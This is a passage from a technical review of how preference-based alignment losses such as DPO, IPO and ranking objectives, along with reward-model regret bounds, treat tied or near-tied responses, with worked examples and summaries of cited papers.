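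The exponent 1/β makes the result sensitive to small differences in the vote. If 20 annotators each choose at random, they split 10–10 only 18 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, an 11–9 vote for A makes A 37 times as probable as B, while an 11–9 vote for B makes B 1.5 times as probable as A. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets don't provide even this many votes, because they either use a single annotator or release only the majority's choice.

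With a single label for A, the loss is −log σ(d). It falls from 0.69 at d = 0 to 0.05 at d = 3 and keeps falling as d grows. At β = 0.1, a gap of 3 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 10¹³. An infinite ratio would be correct if everyone always preferred A, but one person's label does not show that. In practice, d stays limited because developers stop training early and opposite labels on similar prompts partly cancel, but neither effect is part of the loss.

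Identity preference optimization (IPO; Azar and colleagues, 2023) has a finite target. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO's loss amounts to (d − 1/2)², so a label for A moves d to 1/2 and no further. At β = 0.1, this still makes A 742 times as probable as B. With many annotators, if a share α prefers A, the optimum is d = α − 1/2. An even split again gives the reference ratio, and a 55 percent preference for A gives a ratio of 8 to 1, compared with 37 to 1 under DPO.

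Asadi and colleagues attribute the finite target to IPO's soft labels, not to its squared loss. The logistic loss also has a finite target if the winner's label is 1 − ε instead of 1, as in conservative DPO. That target can still be very large. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, fitting one label multiplies the ratio by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

The usual hinge loss, found in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), is max(0, δ − log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)]), which is zero once the winner is e^δ times as probable as the loser. It does not use π_ref. If annotators split evenly, every ratio between e^(−δ) and e^δ has the same loss, so the loss does not determine the split within that range. Any majority, whether 51–49 or 99–1, moves the optimum to a ratio of e^δ in favor of the response it prefers.

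| Loss, at β = 0.1 | Best ratio of A to B, even split | Best ratio of A to B, one label for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 to 1 | No limit |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 5 to 1 | About 17 billion to 1 |
| IPO | 5 to 1 | 742 to 1 |
| Hinge, δ = 1 | Anything from 1 to 2.7 up to 2.7 to 1 | Anything above 2.7 to 1 |

Losses on longer rankings have the same problem. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of a ranking y₁, …, y_k is

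∏ᵢ exp(r(yᵢ)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(r(yⱼ)).

Under the true rewards in the example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D are equally likely, at 10.5 percent each. Many annotators would produce both equally often, so the fitted gap between A and B would be zero. But with only one ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gap between first and second place grows, just as it does for the gap between second and third. Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) brought this kind of loss to language models. Another list method, RRHF, penalizes the model when its likelihoods disagree with the observed ranking, and a strict ranking cannot show that two responses are equal.

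### One equation for two probabilities

A pairwise loss constrains the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not the probabilities themselves. In the example, the loss on the tied pair is the same whether a policy gives A and B 50 and 10 percent, 83 and 17 percent, or 5 and 1 percent. With 5 and 1 percent, the policy gives a wrong answer 94 percent of the time.

Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with a strict preference, setting β = 1 and ε = 1/11 and giving the winner a reference probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01. The loss is then lowest whenever the winner is 20 times as probable as the loser. This holds if the probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.02, but also if they fall to 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which gives a ratio of only 5 and must be a slip.) A loss meant to favour the preferred response can therefore reduce its probability, and they list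 several groups who observed this in practice.

More comparisons determine the policy only if they link all the responses. Comparing A with each of the other three fixes three ratios, and because the probabilities must sum to one, these ratios determine all four. But DPO evaluates its loss only on responses in the dataset. If D never appears there, a policy that gives D 90 percent of the probability can have the same loss as one that almost never produces it. In RLHF, the KL penalty would penalize the first policy heavily, because it is computed on responses sampled from the policy during training, and these would include D.

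C-3DPO, which a later version of the paper renames C2-DPO, adds a second equation:

φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) = φ(π_ref(y_w)) + φ(π_ref(y_l)),

where φ is a monotonic function such as the logarithm. One probability can now rise only if the other falls, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the winner's rises. Their proof needs ε < 1/2, which rules out ties. On a tied pair, the logarithmic version would fix both the ratio and the product of the two probabilities, leaving A and B at exactly 50 and 10 percent. Neither correct answer could then take probability from C. The actual method uses a penalty instead of a hard constraint, so how strongly it holds tied responses in place depends on the penalty's weight. A supervised term that rewards good responses directly is another common remedy.

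### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it can't. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds instead, assuming unlimited data and annotators who follow Bradley–Terry exactly. It finds the implicit reward r that minimizes

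Σ n(y, y′) KL(P_{r*}(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_r(y preferred to y′)),

where r ranges over the rewards the policy class can express and n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. If r* is among those rewards, DPO recovers it and arrives at the RLHF policy. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain.

Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one parameter, θ, that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform. Raising the probability of the first response lowers the probability of the second, which is the best. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair and sets θ to about 1/β. At β = 10, the best response's probability falls from 33.3 to 30.1 percent, and expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. With equal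 numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, θ becomes negative and the best response becomes more likely.

The same policy class also fails when responses tie. Suppose the first two responses are equally good, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and most comparisons are again between the first and third. At β = 1, the probabilities become 66.5, 9.0 and 24.5 percent, so the second response is less probable than the bad one even though it is tied for best. A language model is much more flexible than a policy with one parameter, so this example proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted reward is not limited to what the policy can express.

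### Letting annotators report a tie

Statisticians extended Bradley–Terry to ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold κ, which gives

P(A beats B) = σ(d − κ),
P(tie) = (e^(2κ) − 1) σ(d − κ) σ(−d − κ).

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

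P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)),
P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A beats B).

Davidson's version keeps a property of Bradley–Terry that Rao and Kupper's loses, which is that the odds of A winning against B winning equal e^d. Chen, Yang and colleagues choose κ = log 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time:

| Gap d | Rao–Kupper: better wins / tie / worse wins | Davidson: better wins / tie / worse wins |
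|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

They put the implicit gap into these formulas to get two new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D. For a pair with a tie label, both losses are lowest at d = 0. One tie label therefore has an effect that ordinary DPO gets only when many annotators split evenly. The target is still the reference ratio, so A would remain five times as probable as B. For a pair with a win label, the optimal gap is still infinite.

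To test the losses, Chen, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response labelled as the winner, lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference policy. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same data but with the tied pairs labelled as ties, performed about as well as DPO trained without tied pairs and stayed closer to the reference.

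The gaps on unseen Chinese–English translations show what changed. These are means and standard deviations of d at β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs strongly favours one translation in nearly every tied pair. Its average gap on ties is near zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancel out. So discarding ties from the data doesn't teach the model to be indifferent between good answers. When Chen, Yang and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify unseen pairs, this model recognized 33 percent of ties, compared with 72 percent for DPO-RK. However, DPO-RK was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75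 percent compared with 87 percent.

The improvement is smaller in terms of probabilities. At β = 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap for DPO-RK is 1.3, and a gap of that size multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference model by e¹³, or about 440,000. At β = 1, the standard deviation is 1.7 and the factor is about 5.5. If β is small, a tie-aware loss can make implicit rewards nearly equal and still leave a model that almost never generates one of two good responses.

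The experiments also used automatic scores to define ties, and for summaries they used a DPO model's own gaps. Ties reported by people are harder to interpret. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference, where nothing a person cares about separates two options, from conflict, where strong considerations point in opposite directions. Under the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, both count as evidence of nearly equal reward. That may be wrong for someone torn between a blunt answer and a kind one, who might be unhappy with a random choice. Still, in Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when one report covered both indifference and conflict.

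### Using ties to correct the model

Ties can also be useful as training data. Suppose annotators tend to choose longer answers whether or not they are better. DPO will learn to favour length, and more data of the same kind won't help. Pairs of answers that differ only in length, with each winner chosen by coin flip, give the model evidence that length doesn't matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these ties are worth training on.

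The ordinary DPO loss has no tie outcome. Averaged over both possible winners, the loss on a tie is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the model's implicit reward gap between the two responses. The size of its gradient is proportional to tanh(|d|/2), so the gradient is zero if the model is indifferent. Otherwise it pushes the model toward indifference, and more strongly when the gap is larger.

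The full effect of a tie also depends on its direction, because training on it changes other parameters and may make the model rely more on irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues derive the first-order effect of each tie for a log-linear policy, but computing it requires the curvature of the loss and knowledge of which features are irrelevant. They therefore propose training on the ties with the largest |d|, which takes less computation. If the differences in irrelevant features follow a particular Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to d tanh(d/2), and no other rule based only on the gaps does better on average than this one.

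They tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as a building's age correlated with quality during training. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis during training. The test data reversed both correlations. With 500 ties, the rule reached 92.1 percent accuracy on hotels and 68.4 percent on emojis, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 percent for ties chosen at random.

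These results don't contradict the drop in performance that Chen, Yang and colleagues found when they added ties to ordinary DPO. Their labels always favoured the response with the slightly higher score, while Moya and colleagues assigned winners at random. Only Moya and colleagues measured accuracy after a correlation reversed. They leave open where reliable ties come from. In the hotel task, an edit could change only the irrelevant fields, but few edits to ordinary text change only what is irrelevant.

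### Rankings of more than two responses

Newer objectives learn from whole rankings, which makes ties more likely to appear in the data. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), in which an annotator sees several responses and either picks the best one or ranks the top k in strict order, leaving the rest unordered. If annotators rank the top two answers in the example, they can leave C and D tied but must still order A and B. If they pick only the best answer and choose A, B counts as a loser along with C and D.

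How much this matters depends on the choice model behind the loss. With the multinomial logit model, which is Bradley–Terry for more than two options, equally frequent votes for A and B give a gap d of zero. Tang and Feng's other model, Mallows-RMJ, is based on complete orderings of the responses, which don't allow ties. Its loss for a pair is a positive constant times σ(−d). Since σ(−d) + σ(d) = 1, evenly split votes make the total loss the same at every d, so minimizing it doesn't determine the ratio of A to B. If either response has a majority, however small, the optimal gap is infinite.

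Another objective for ranked data, f-RPO, excludes ties. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) assume that the utility of a random response has a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. They also train only on rankings whose neighbouring scores are well separated. Their method raises the implicit rewards of high-ranked responses and lowers those of low-ranked ones, using a loss derived from an f-divergence between the two groups.

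Applying their formulas to a tie anyway gives different answers for different divergences. The reverse-KL loss for a pair is exp(−s(y_w)) + s(y_l), where s(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward. If votes split evenly, this loss is lowest when s(A) and s(B) are both zero, so it fixes both probabilities at their reference values, not just their ratio. With only one label, the loss has no lower bound and keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero. In the total-variation version, evenly split votes cancel and leave both probabilities undetermined.

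Haldar and colleagues prove that the implicit rewards at the optimum never reverse the true ranking. The policy's probabilities also follow that ranking if β ≤ Δ/b for every neighbouring pair in which the reference policy favours the lower-ranked response. Here Δ is the higher-ranked response's learned reward minus the other's, and b is the log of the lower-ranked response's reference probability divided by the other's. If a forced ranking puts B above A, and the reference policy makes A five times as likely as B, then b = log 5 ≈ 1.61. As A and B become equally good, Δ shrinks to zero, and so does the largest β that satisfies the condition.

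### Whether the trained model ranks responses correctly

DPO's implicit rewards can order two responses correctly while the model still gives the preferred one a lower probability. In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which π(y_w) ≥ π(y_l), for four public models trained on preferences. Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-chat scored between 40 and 42 percent. After correction for response length they scored 53 or 54 percent, which is close to guessing.

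Chen, Malladi and colleagues used the formula for π(A)/π(B) to calculate the accuracy each model would have if it had optimized its objective perfectly on the true preferences. The median over a range of β was 93 to 99 percent without the length correction and 73 to 98 percent with it. The models' actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower, a shortfall they call the *alignment gap*.

They blame the reference policy's initial errors. Let c = log[π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)], which is positive if the reference policy favours the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair is then

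−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] + βc).

When the policy gives the two responses equal probability, the first term inside σ is zero and the loss is −log σ(βc). The ranking is therefore correct if and only if the loss is at most this value.

For B against C in the example, c = log 3.9 ≈ 1.36. At β = 0.1, the loss only has to fall from 0.69 to 0.63 to put B ahead. Whole responses can have a much larger c. If the preferred response has 200 extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, c is about 45, and the loss must fall to 0.011. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ordered training pairs had changed order when validation loss reached its minimum. Training mostly widened the gaps on pairs the model already ordered correctly.

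In 2026, Haldar and colleagues also found low ranking accuracy when they tested how well length-corrected probabilities reproduced a reward model's rankings. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, pairwise accuracy rose from 51.6 percent before training to 56.7 percent with the best version of f-RPO. For a model that already ranked responses fairly well, DPO raised the rank correlation only from 0.439 to 0.448. These results suggest that low ranking accuracy was not limited to the models of 2024, though they don't replicate the earlier work because the models, data and source of preferences all differ.

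One good objection to the measure is that neither order is correct when two responses tie, and a policy that keeps the reference ratio is doing what the objective asks. Forced labels on such pairs are random, so any policy agrees with them about half the time. If 30 percent of the pairs in a test set are ties, even a perfect ranker scores about 85 percent. The idealized figures have a similar problem, because a small panel can unanimously prefer one of two tied responses. Four annotators who choose at random all agree one time in eight, and the formula then treats the pair as a near-certain preference that the model failed to learn.

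Ties can't account for the whole result, though. A perfect ranker would score as low as 54 percent only if 92 percent of the pairs were ties. Ties also pull accuracy toward 50 percent, so they can't explain scores of 40 to 42 percent. Length explains those scores better, since annotators usually prefer the longer response and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

Even without ties, the exact optimum may not rank responses correctly. At β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum for the example gives the wrong answer C more often than the right answer B, because the reference policy strongly favours C. Implicit rewards measure the change from the reference policy, so they can be accurate when probabilities are not. This is why the DPO model in the translation experiment could classify 87 percent of clear pairs correctly while public DPO models scored near 50 percent on ranking accuracy.

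Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model was still close to the reference policy. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

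## Guarantees that need one clearly best response

A reward model that only has to pick the best response can be quite inaccurate and still pick it every time. Suppose the best response y* has a true reward at least m above every other response, and let h be the reward model's largest error, |r̂(y) − r*(y)|, on any response. Then for any other response y,

r̂(y*) − r̂(y) ≥ (r*(y*) − h) − (r*(y) + h) ≥ m − 2h.

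If h is less than half the margin, the right-hand side is positive, so the reward model ranks y* first. Reducing the error further does not change that choice. Even without a margin, similar algebra shows that the top-ranked response is at most 2h worse than the best one.

But h covers every response the reference policy can produce, even rare ones. In the four-response example, the margin is 1, so errors below 0.5 would be harmless, but the error on the rarely seen D is 2.

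KL-regularized regret has no such threshold. When the errors are small compared with β, expanding β KL(π̂‖π_β) to second order gives roughly Var(r̂ − r*)/(2β), where the variance is over responses drawn from π_β. Any error that differs between responses therefore increases this regret. The error of a fitted reward typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the regret shrinks like 1/n, and its sum over T rounds grows like log T. Wu and colleagues prove their online rate in a similar way, bounding each round's regret by the expected square of the learner's remaining uncertainty, with no margin in the bound.

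### Exponentially fast identification

Kang builds the half-margin argument into a theorem about RLHF. He measures *temperature-zero regret*,

G(r̂) = E_x[r*(x, y*(x)) − r*(x, ŷ(x))],

where ŷ(x) is the response that r̂ ranks first for prompt x. Temperature is the usual name for the amount of randomness in sampling, and at temperature zero a system always returns its top choice.

He assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is in the class of rewards the learner searches, and that the learner minimizes its loss exactly. The class must also meet two conditions:

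- **Compactness.** For any chosen precision, a finite list of rewards from the class approximates all the others, and the class contains its own limits. Each reward must also vary continuously with the response.
- **Margin.** On almost every prompt, every reward in the class has a unique best response, at least m above any alternative the reference policy can produce.

With n comparisons drawn from the reference policy, expected temperature-zero regret is then at most 2ΔN exp(−cn), where Δ is the largest possible loss, N is the length of the finite list at a certain precision, and c is a positive constant that depends on the class. In the online version, the learner repeatedly samples responses from its current KL-regularized policy, collects a comparison, and refits the reward.

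| | KL-regularized regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, after n comparisons | O(1/n) | O(exp(−cn)) |
| Online, total over T rounds | O(log T) | O(1) |

The proof has five steps:

1. Two rewards in the class that differ by less than m/2 everywhere rank the same response first.
2. A finite list approximates the class to that precision, so the class contains only finitely many rules for choosing a response.
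3. Any two distinct rules disagree on at least some fixed share of prompts, and each disagreement costs at least m. Regret is therefore either zero or above a fixed floor.
4. A reward whose regret is above the floor predicts annotators' choices worse than the true reward does, by at least some amount γ in average loss.
5. The chance that n random comparisons hide a difference of γ falls exponentially with n.

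In online learning, the comparisons must keep covering the alternative responses. The KL-regularized policy ensures this by giving each response at least exp(−2B/β) times its reference probability, where B is the largest absolute reward. The error probabilities then shrink geometrically from round to round, so their sum is finite.

The online constant can be enormous. For pairwise comparisons with B = 1 and β = 0.1, Kang's formula allows more than 10³⁷ rounds before the exponential decline begins. The measure also scores only the top-ranked response, so it omits the poor responses that annotators still see when the randomized policy samples them. Kang (2026) notes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that in bandit problems, where every option the learner tries counts toward regret, a positive gap usually gives logarithmic regret, and bounded regret requires extra structure. So part of the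 difference between O(1) and O(log T) comes from what each measure counts.

In Kang's simulation, learning was much faster than the constants suggest. The simulation used six possible responses, a uniform reference policy and prompts described by five numbers. In 50 online runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, average regret per round fell to almost zero well before round 100. In 200 offline runs, an exponential curve explained 87.5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, while a 1/n curve explained 65.6 percent. The fitted exponential halves about every 144 comparisons.

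### A margin for every candidate reward

Requiring a margin for every reward in the class, as well as for the true one, is very restrictive. If we change the parameters smoothly from a reward that ranks A first to one that ranks D first, the top two scores must be equal at some point, and the reward at that point has no margin.

A class with smoothly adjustable parameters can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its rewards choose the same response on almost every prompt. In that case the learner already knows the best response and needs no data. Kang does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from step 1 of his proof. It applies to his examples of compact classes, which are linear and neural reward models with bounded parameters, if the parameters can take any value in a ball or a box. The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

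He acknowledges that his simulation has the same problem. The fitted class includes a reward function that gives every response zero, which ties all six, so the experiment illustrates the prediction but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Even a margin on the true reward was rare among randomly generated problems. Kang's script generated problems until it found one in which the best response's true reward exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. It rejected 46 problems before accepting the 47th, whose smallest gap was 0.27 and whose average gap was 1.90. Although each prompt had only six responses, every rejected problem had a near tie on at least one prompt.

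### Exact ties

The theorem excludes the four-response example outright, since A and B share the highest reward. A modified version does cover it. The margin condition now applies only to the true reward, and the margin runs from the optimal set to the next best response. The following is a derivation made here from Kang's lemmas, not a result he states:

1. If h < m/2, the reward model scores every response in the optimal set above every response outside it. The top-ranked response is then one of the best, and regret is zero.
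2. Kang proves, without using the margin, that a reward in the class can match the true reward's average loss only by agreeing with it on every response the reference policy can produce. By compactness, all rewards with h ≥ m/2 therefore have an excess loss of at least some γ′ > 0.
3. His concentration argument shows that the chance of fitting one of those rewards falls exponentially with n.

Temperature-zero regret is again exponentially small in the offline setting, and total regret is bounded in the online setting. The floor in step 3 of the original proof is no longer necessary, because regret is zero for every reward close enough to the true reward.

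Applying the margin condition to the whole class but measuring the margin from the optimal set would not work as well. With m = 1, such a class could contain a reward that scores A and B at exactly 1 each, but not one that scores them at 1.1 and 0.9. Fitting a reward to noisy votes almost always produces unequal scores like these.

The example also shows that the general constants are too loose to guide how much data to collect, even though the decay is exponential. Because only about 2 percent of comparisons involve D, γ′ is at most 0.009 if the class contains both r* and r̂. Under Kang's formula, the bound then takes about 19 million comparisons on this one prompt to fall by a factor of e. A direct calculation for these two rewards alone shows that the chance of the data favouring r̂ falls by that factor at least every 480 comparisons or so.

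When responses A and B are equally good, no amount of data guarantees that the learner will settle on one of them as best. Annotators are equally likely to prefer either, so the fitted gap r̂(A) − r̂(B) scatters around zero. More data narrows the scatter, but the gap is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of all large datasets would rank A first. The learner can still recover the whole randomized KL-regularized policy, because the policy's split between A and B settles at 5 to 1 once the scatter is small compared with β.

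Low regret likewise guarantees a high total probability for the optimal set, but no minimum probability for any one response in it. This is because a policy that gives probability q to responses outside the set loses at least mq in true reward. For example, restricting the reference policy to {A, B} loses no true reward, yet gives A a probability of only 0.83.

For the KL-regularized optimum computed from a learned reward, the probability outside the optimal set is at most

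((1 − P)/P) exp(−(m − 2h)/β),

where P is the set's reference probability. This extends the earlier bound for an accurate reward, again as a derivation made here. If the largest error in the example were 0.2 instead of 2, the policy at β = 0.1 would give a wrong answer less than 0.2 percent of the time. But the ratio of A to B could be anywhere from 273 to 1 down to 1 to 11.

### Near ties

Suppose B's true reward were 0.98 instead of 1. A is now the unique best response, so the uniqueness assumption holds, but the margin is only 0.02 and the half-margin argument requires errors below 0.01. Direct votes between two responses show how expensive it is to find the better one:

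| Gap in true reward | Votes for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Loss from choosing the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | About 27,000 | 0.02 |

A guarantee that depends on the smallest margin gets weaker as the gap between two responses shrinks, even though choosing the wrong one loses less. Aiming for the group {A, B} instead fixes this. Any error below 0.5 still ranks A or B above both C and D, and the loss is then at most 0.02.

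Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for learners that observe rewards instead of comparisons. They measure the margin Δ(x) from the optimal set, allow any rule for breaking ties, and assume that

P(0 < Δ(x) ≤ t) ≤ (t/t₀)^α for every t > 0.

The strict inequality on the left exempts prompts where all responses tie exactly. If the error of the reward estimate for each response shrinks at a rate a_n, regret shrinks like a_n^(1+α), because an error of size a_n only causes mistakes on prompts with margins of about a_n or less. Those prompts make up a share of about a_n^α, and each mistake loses about a_n in reward.

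With a_n = 1/√n, regret falls like 1/√n if α = 0, the case that assumes nothing about near ties, and like 1/n if α = 1. If no margin lies between 0 and t₀, regret falls exponentially. Hu and colleagues expect α = 1 in typical problems with continuous inputs, and in a simulated one, regret fell at a rate of about n^(−0.96). Applying their theorem to a reward model trained on comparisons would require the same kind of error bound for every response, including rare ones like D.

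A small change to a margin condition can determine whether it allows ties. The condition in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) limits the share of prompts on which the best response beats a rival with probability at most 1/2 + t. An exact tie has probability 1/2, so it counts toward that share at every t. If 10 percent of prompts had tied best responses, the condition would fail, even though either of the tied responses would be an optimal choice.

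Under the margin condition, regret is at most a constant times the squared reward error to the power 1/(3 − 2α), compared with 1/3 without the condition. As α approaches 1, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of order 0.001 instead of 0.1. This comparison overstates the benefit of the margin, because a power of 1/2, or about 0.03, holds with no margin and any number of ties. The true reward lost on a prompt is at most the sum of the errors on two responses, so this bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

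Kang defends the uniform margin as a convention that merges responses whose quality differs too little for people to notice. But if merging means giving those responses equal rewards, it creates the ties that his condition excludes. His defence better supports measuring the margin from the set of optimal responses. Treating the merged responses as one would restore uniqueness, but small differences add up. People might be unable to tell a quality of 1.00 from 0.98, or 0.98 from 0.96, and still notice the difference between the two ends of a long chain of such steps.

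### Self-rewarding training

Some training methods use the model itself as the source of reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model, log π_t(y). In each round the model generates n pairs of responses, and a loss similar to DPO's moves it toward the KL-regularized optimum for that reward, with π_t as the reference policy. If the optimization is exact, the new policy is proportional to π_t(y)^(1+1/β). (The paper's main objective weights the KL term by 1/β, but its loss and proof weight it by β, as here.)

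Their guarantee concerns how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most

[1/(γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the two most likely responses, on any prompt in any round. c is the lowest probability that any of the models gives its most likely response, and κ₀ is the average of one over the probability that the initial model gives its most likely response.

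Fu and colleagues call the most likely response "optimal", but their theorem does not involve true reward. In the four-response example, one exact round at β = 0.1 raises A from 50 to 94 percent and leaves C with 6 percent. A becomes nearly 49 million times as probable as B, although the two are equally good. If the reference policy had given C 50 percent and A 39, the same round would have raised C, the wrong answer "27", to 94 percent, and this would also be a success by the theorem's definition. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), whose framework the proof draws on, describes the link between such self-rewards and task performance as unclear in advance, but takes earlier successes as strong evidence that a link exists.

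Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit of repeated rounds to the second term in the brackets, which decays exponentially with T. Under their definitions, that term is never larger than the first, because the minimum c includes the initial model and so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The whole bracket therefore lies between 1/√c and 2/√c for every T. In the theorem as stated, all the rounds after the first together improve the bound by less than a factor of two.

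The proof uses the uniqueness assumption to convert a performance gap into a probability. Performance in a round is the average log-probability that the previous model assigns to the new model's responses. Every response other than the previous model's most likely one has a log-probability at least γ lower, so if the new model gives those responses a total probability of q, its performance on that prompt is at least γq below the maximum. Dividing the performance gap by γ therefore bounds the average of q over prompts. Markov's inequality then bounds the share of prompts where q exceeds δ, which adds a factor of 1/δ.

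If two responses tie as most likely, γ is zero and the bound is infinite. Fu and colleagues dismiss exact ties as negligible in models with continuous parameters. That is more reasonable for probabilities than for true rewards, because A and B are equally good but not equally probable. Near ties matter more, because γ is the smallest gap across all prompts and rounds. A single prompt with a gap of 0.001 makes the bound a thousand times larger than a gap of 1 would.

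The conversion step still works if S is the set of all most likely responses and γ measures the gap from S to the rest. By the same reasoning (again derived here), the share of prompts on which S has total probability 1 − δ or less is at most the performance gap divided by γδ. However, the policy no longer concentrates on one response. If two responses start at 45 percent each and a third at 10, exact updates move the first two toward 50 percent but never past it, which Fu and colleagues would class as failure in every round. Extending the full multi-round result would also require redoing their recursion for κ with the total probability of S in place of a single response's probability.

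## How reward-model error turns into lost true reward

Small reward errors are harmless when there is a clear margin, but many prompts have none, and errors on rare responses can exceed any margin. The true reward lost then depends on the size of the errors and how much probability the aligned policy moves to the responses where they occur.

### Worst-case error

Let h again be the largest error |r̂(y) − r*(y)| on any response. The response with the highest learned reward has a true reward at most 2h below the best. This bound is tight. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, errors of −0.5 and +0.5 give both a learned reward of 0.5, and choosing the worse one loses 1, which equals 2h.

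KL regularization makes small errors cheaper, if we measure their cost by KL-regularized regret. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y), and let π̂ be the KL-regularized optimum for r̂. Dividing out the error recovers the optimum for the true reward:

π_β(y) = π̂(y) exp(−e(y)/β) / E_π̂[exp(−e/β)].

KL-regularized regret equals β KL(π̂‖π_β). Substituting the formula for π_β gives

KL(π̂‖π_β) = log E_π̂[exp((ē − e)/β)],

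where ē is the average error under π̂. The quantity (ē − e)/β has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 2h/β. Hoeffding's lemma states that if X has mean zero and stays within an interval of length L, then log E[exp(X)] ≤ L²/8. The divergence is therefore at most h²/(2β²), and the regret is at most h²/(2β).

Halving the error therefore divides this quadratic bound by four. The bound holds for errors of any size, whereas the earlier approximation, the variance of the error divided by 2β, required errors that were small compared with β. The 2h bound also applies to KL-regularized regret, because the penalty is the same under both rewards, and the 2h bound is the tighter of the two when h exceeds 4β. At β = 0.1, the quadratic bound is tighter only for errors below 0.4.

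The factor of 1/β is visible in simulations. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) fits reward models to synthetic comparisons, adding noise to protect individual records. With 1,000 comparisons, average KL-regularized regret was 0.024 at β = 2, about 0.043 at β = 1 and 0.070 at β = 0.5. Each time β was halved, regret grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, slightly less than the factor of 2 in the bound.

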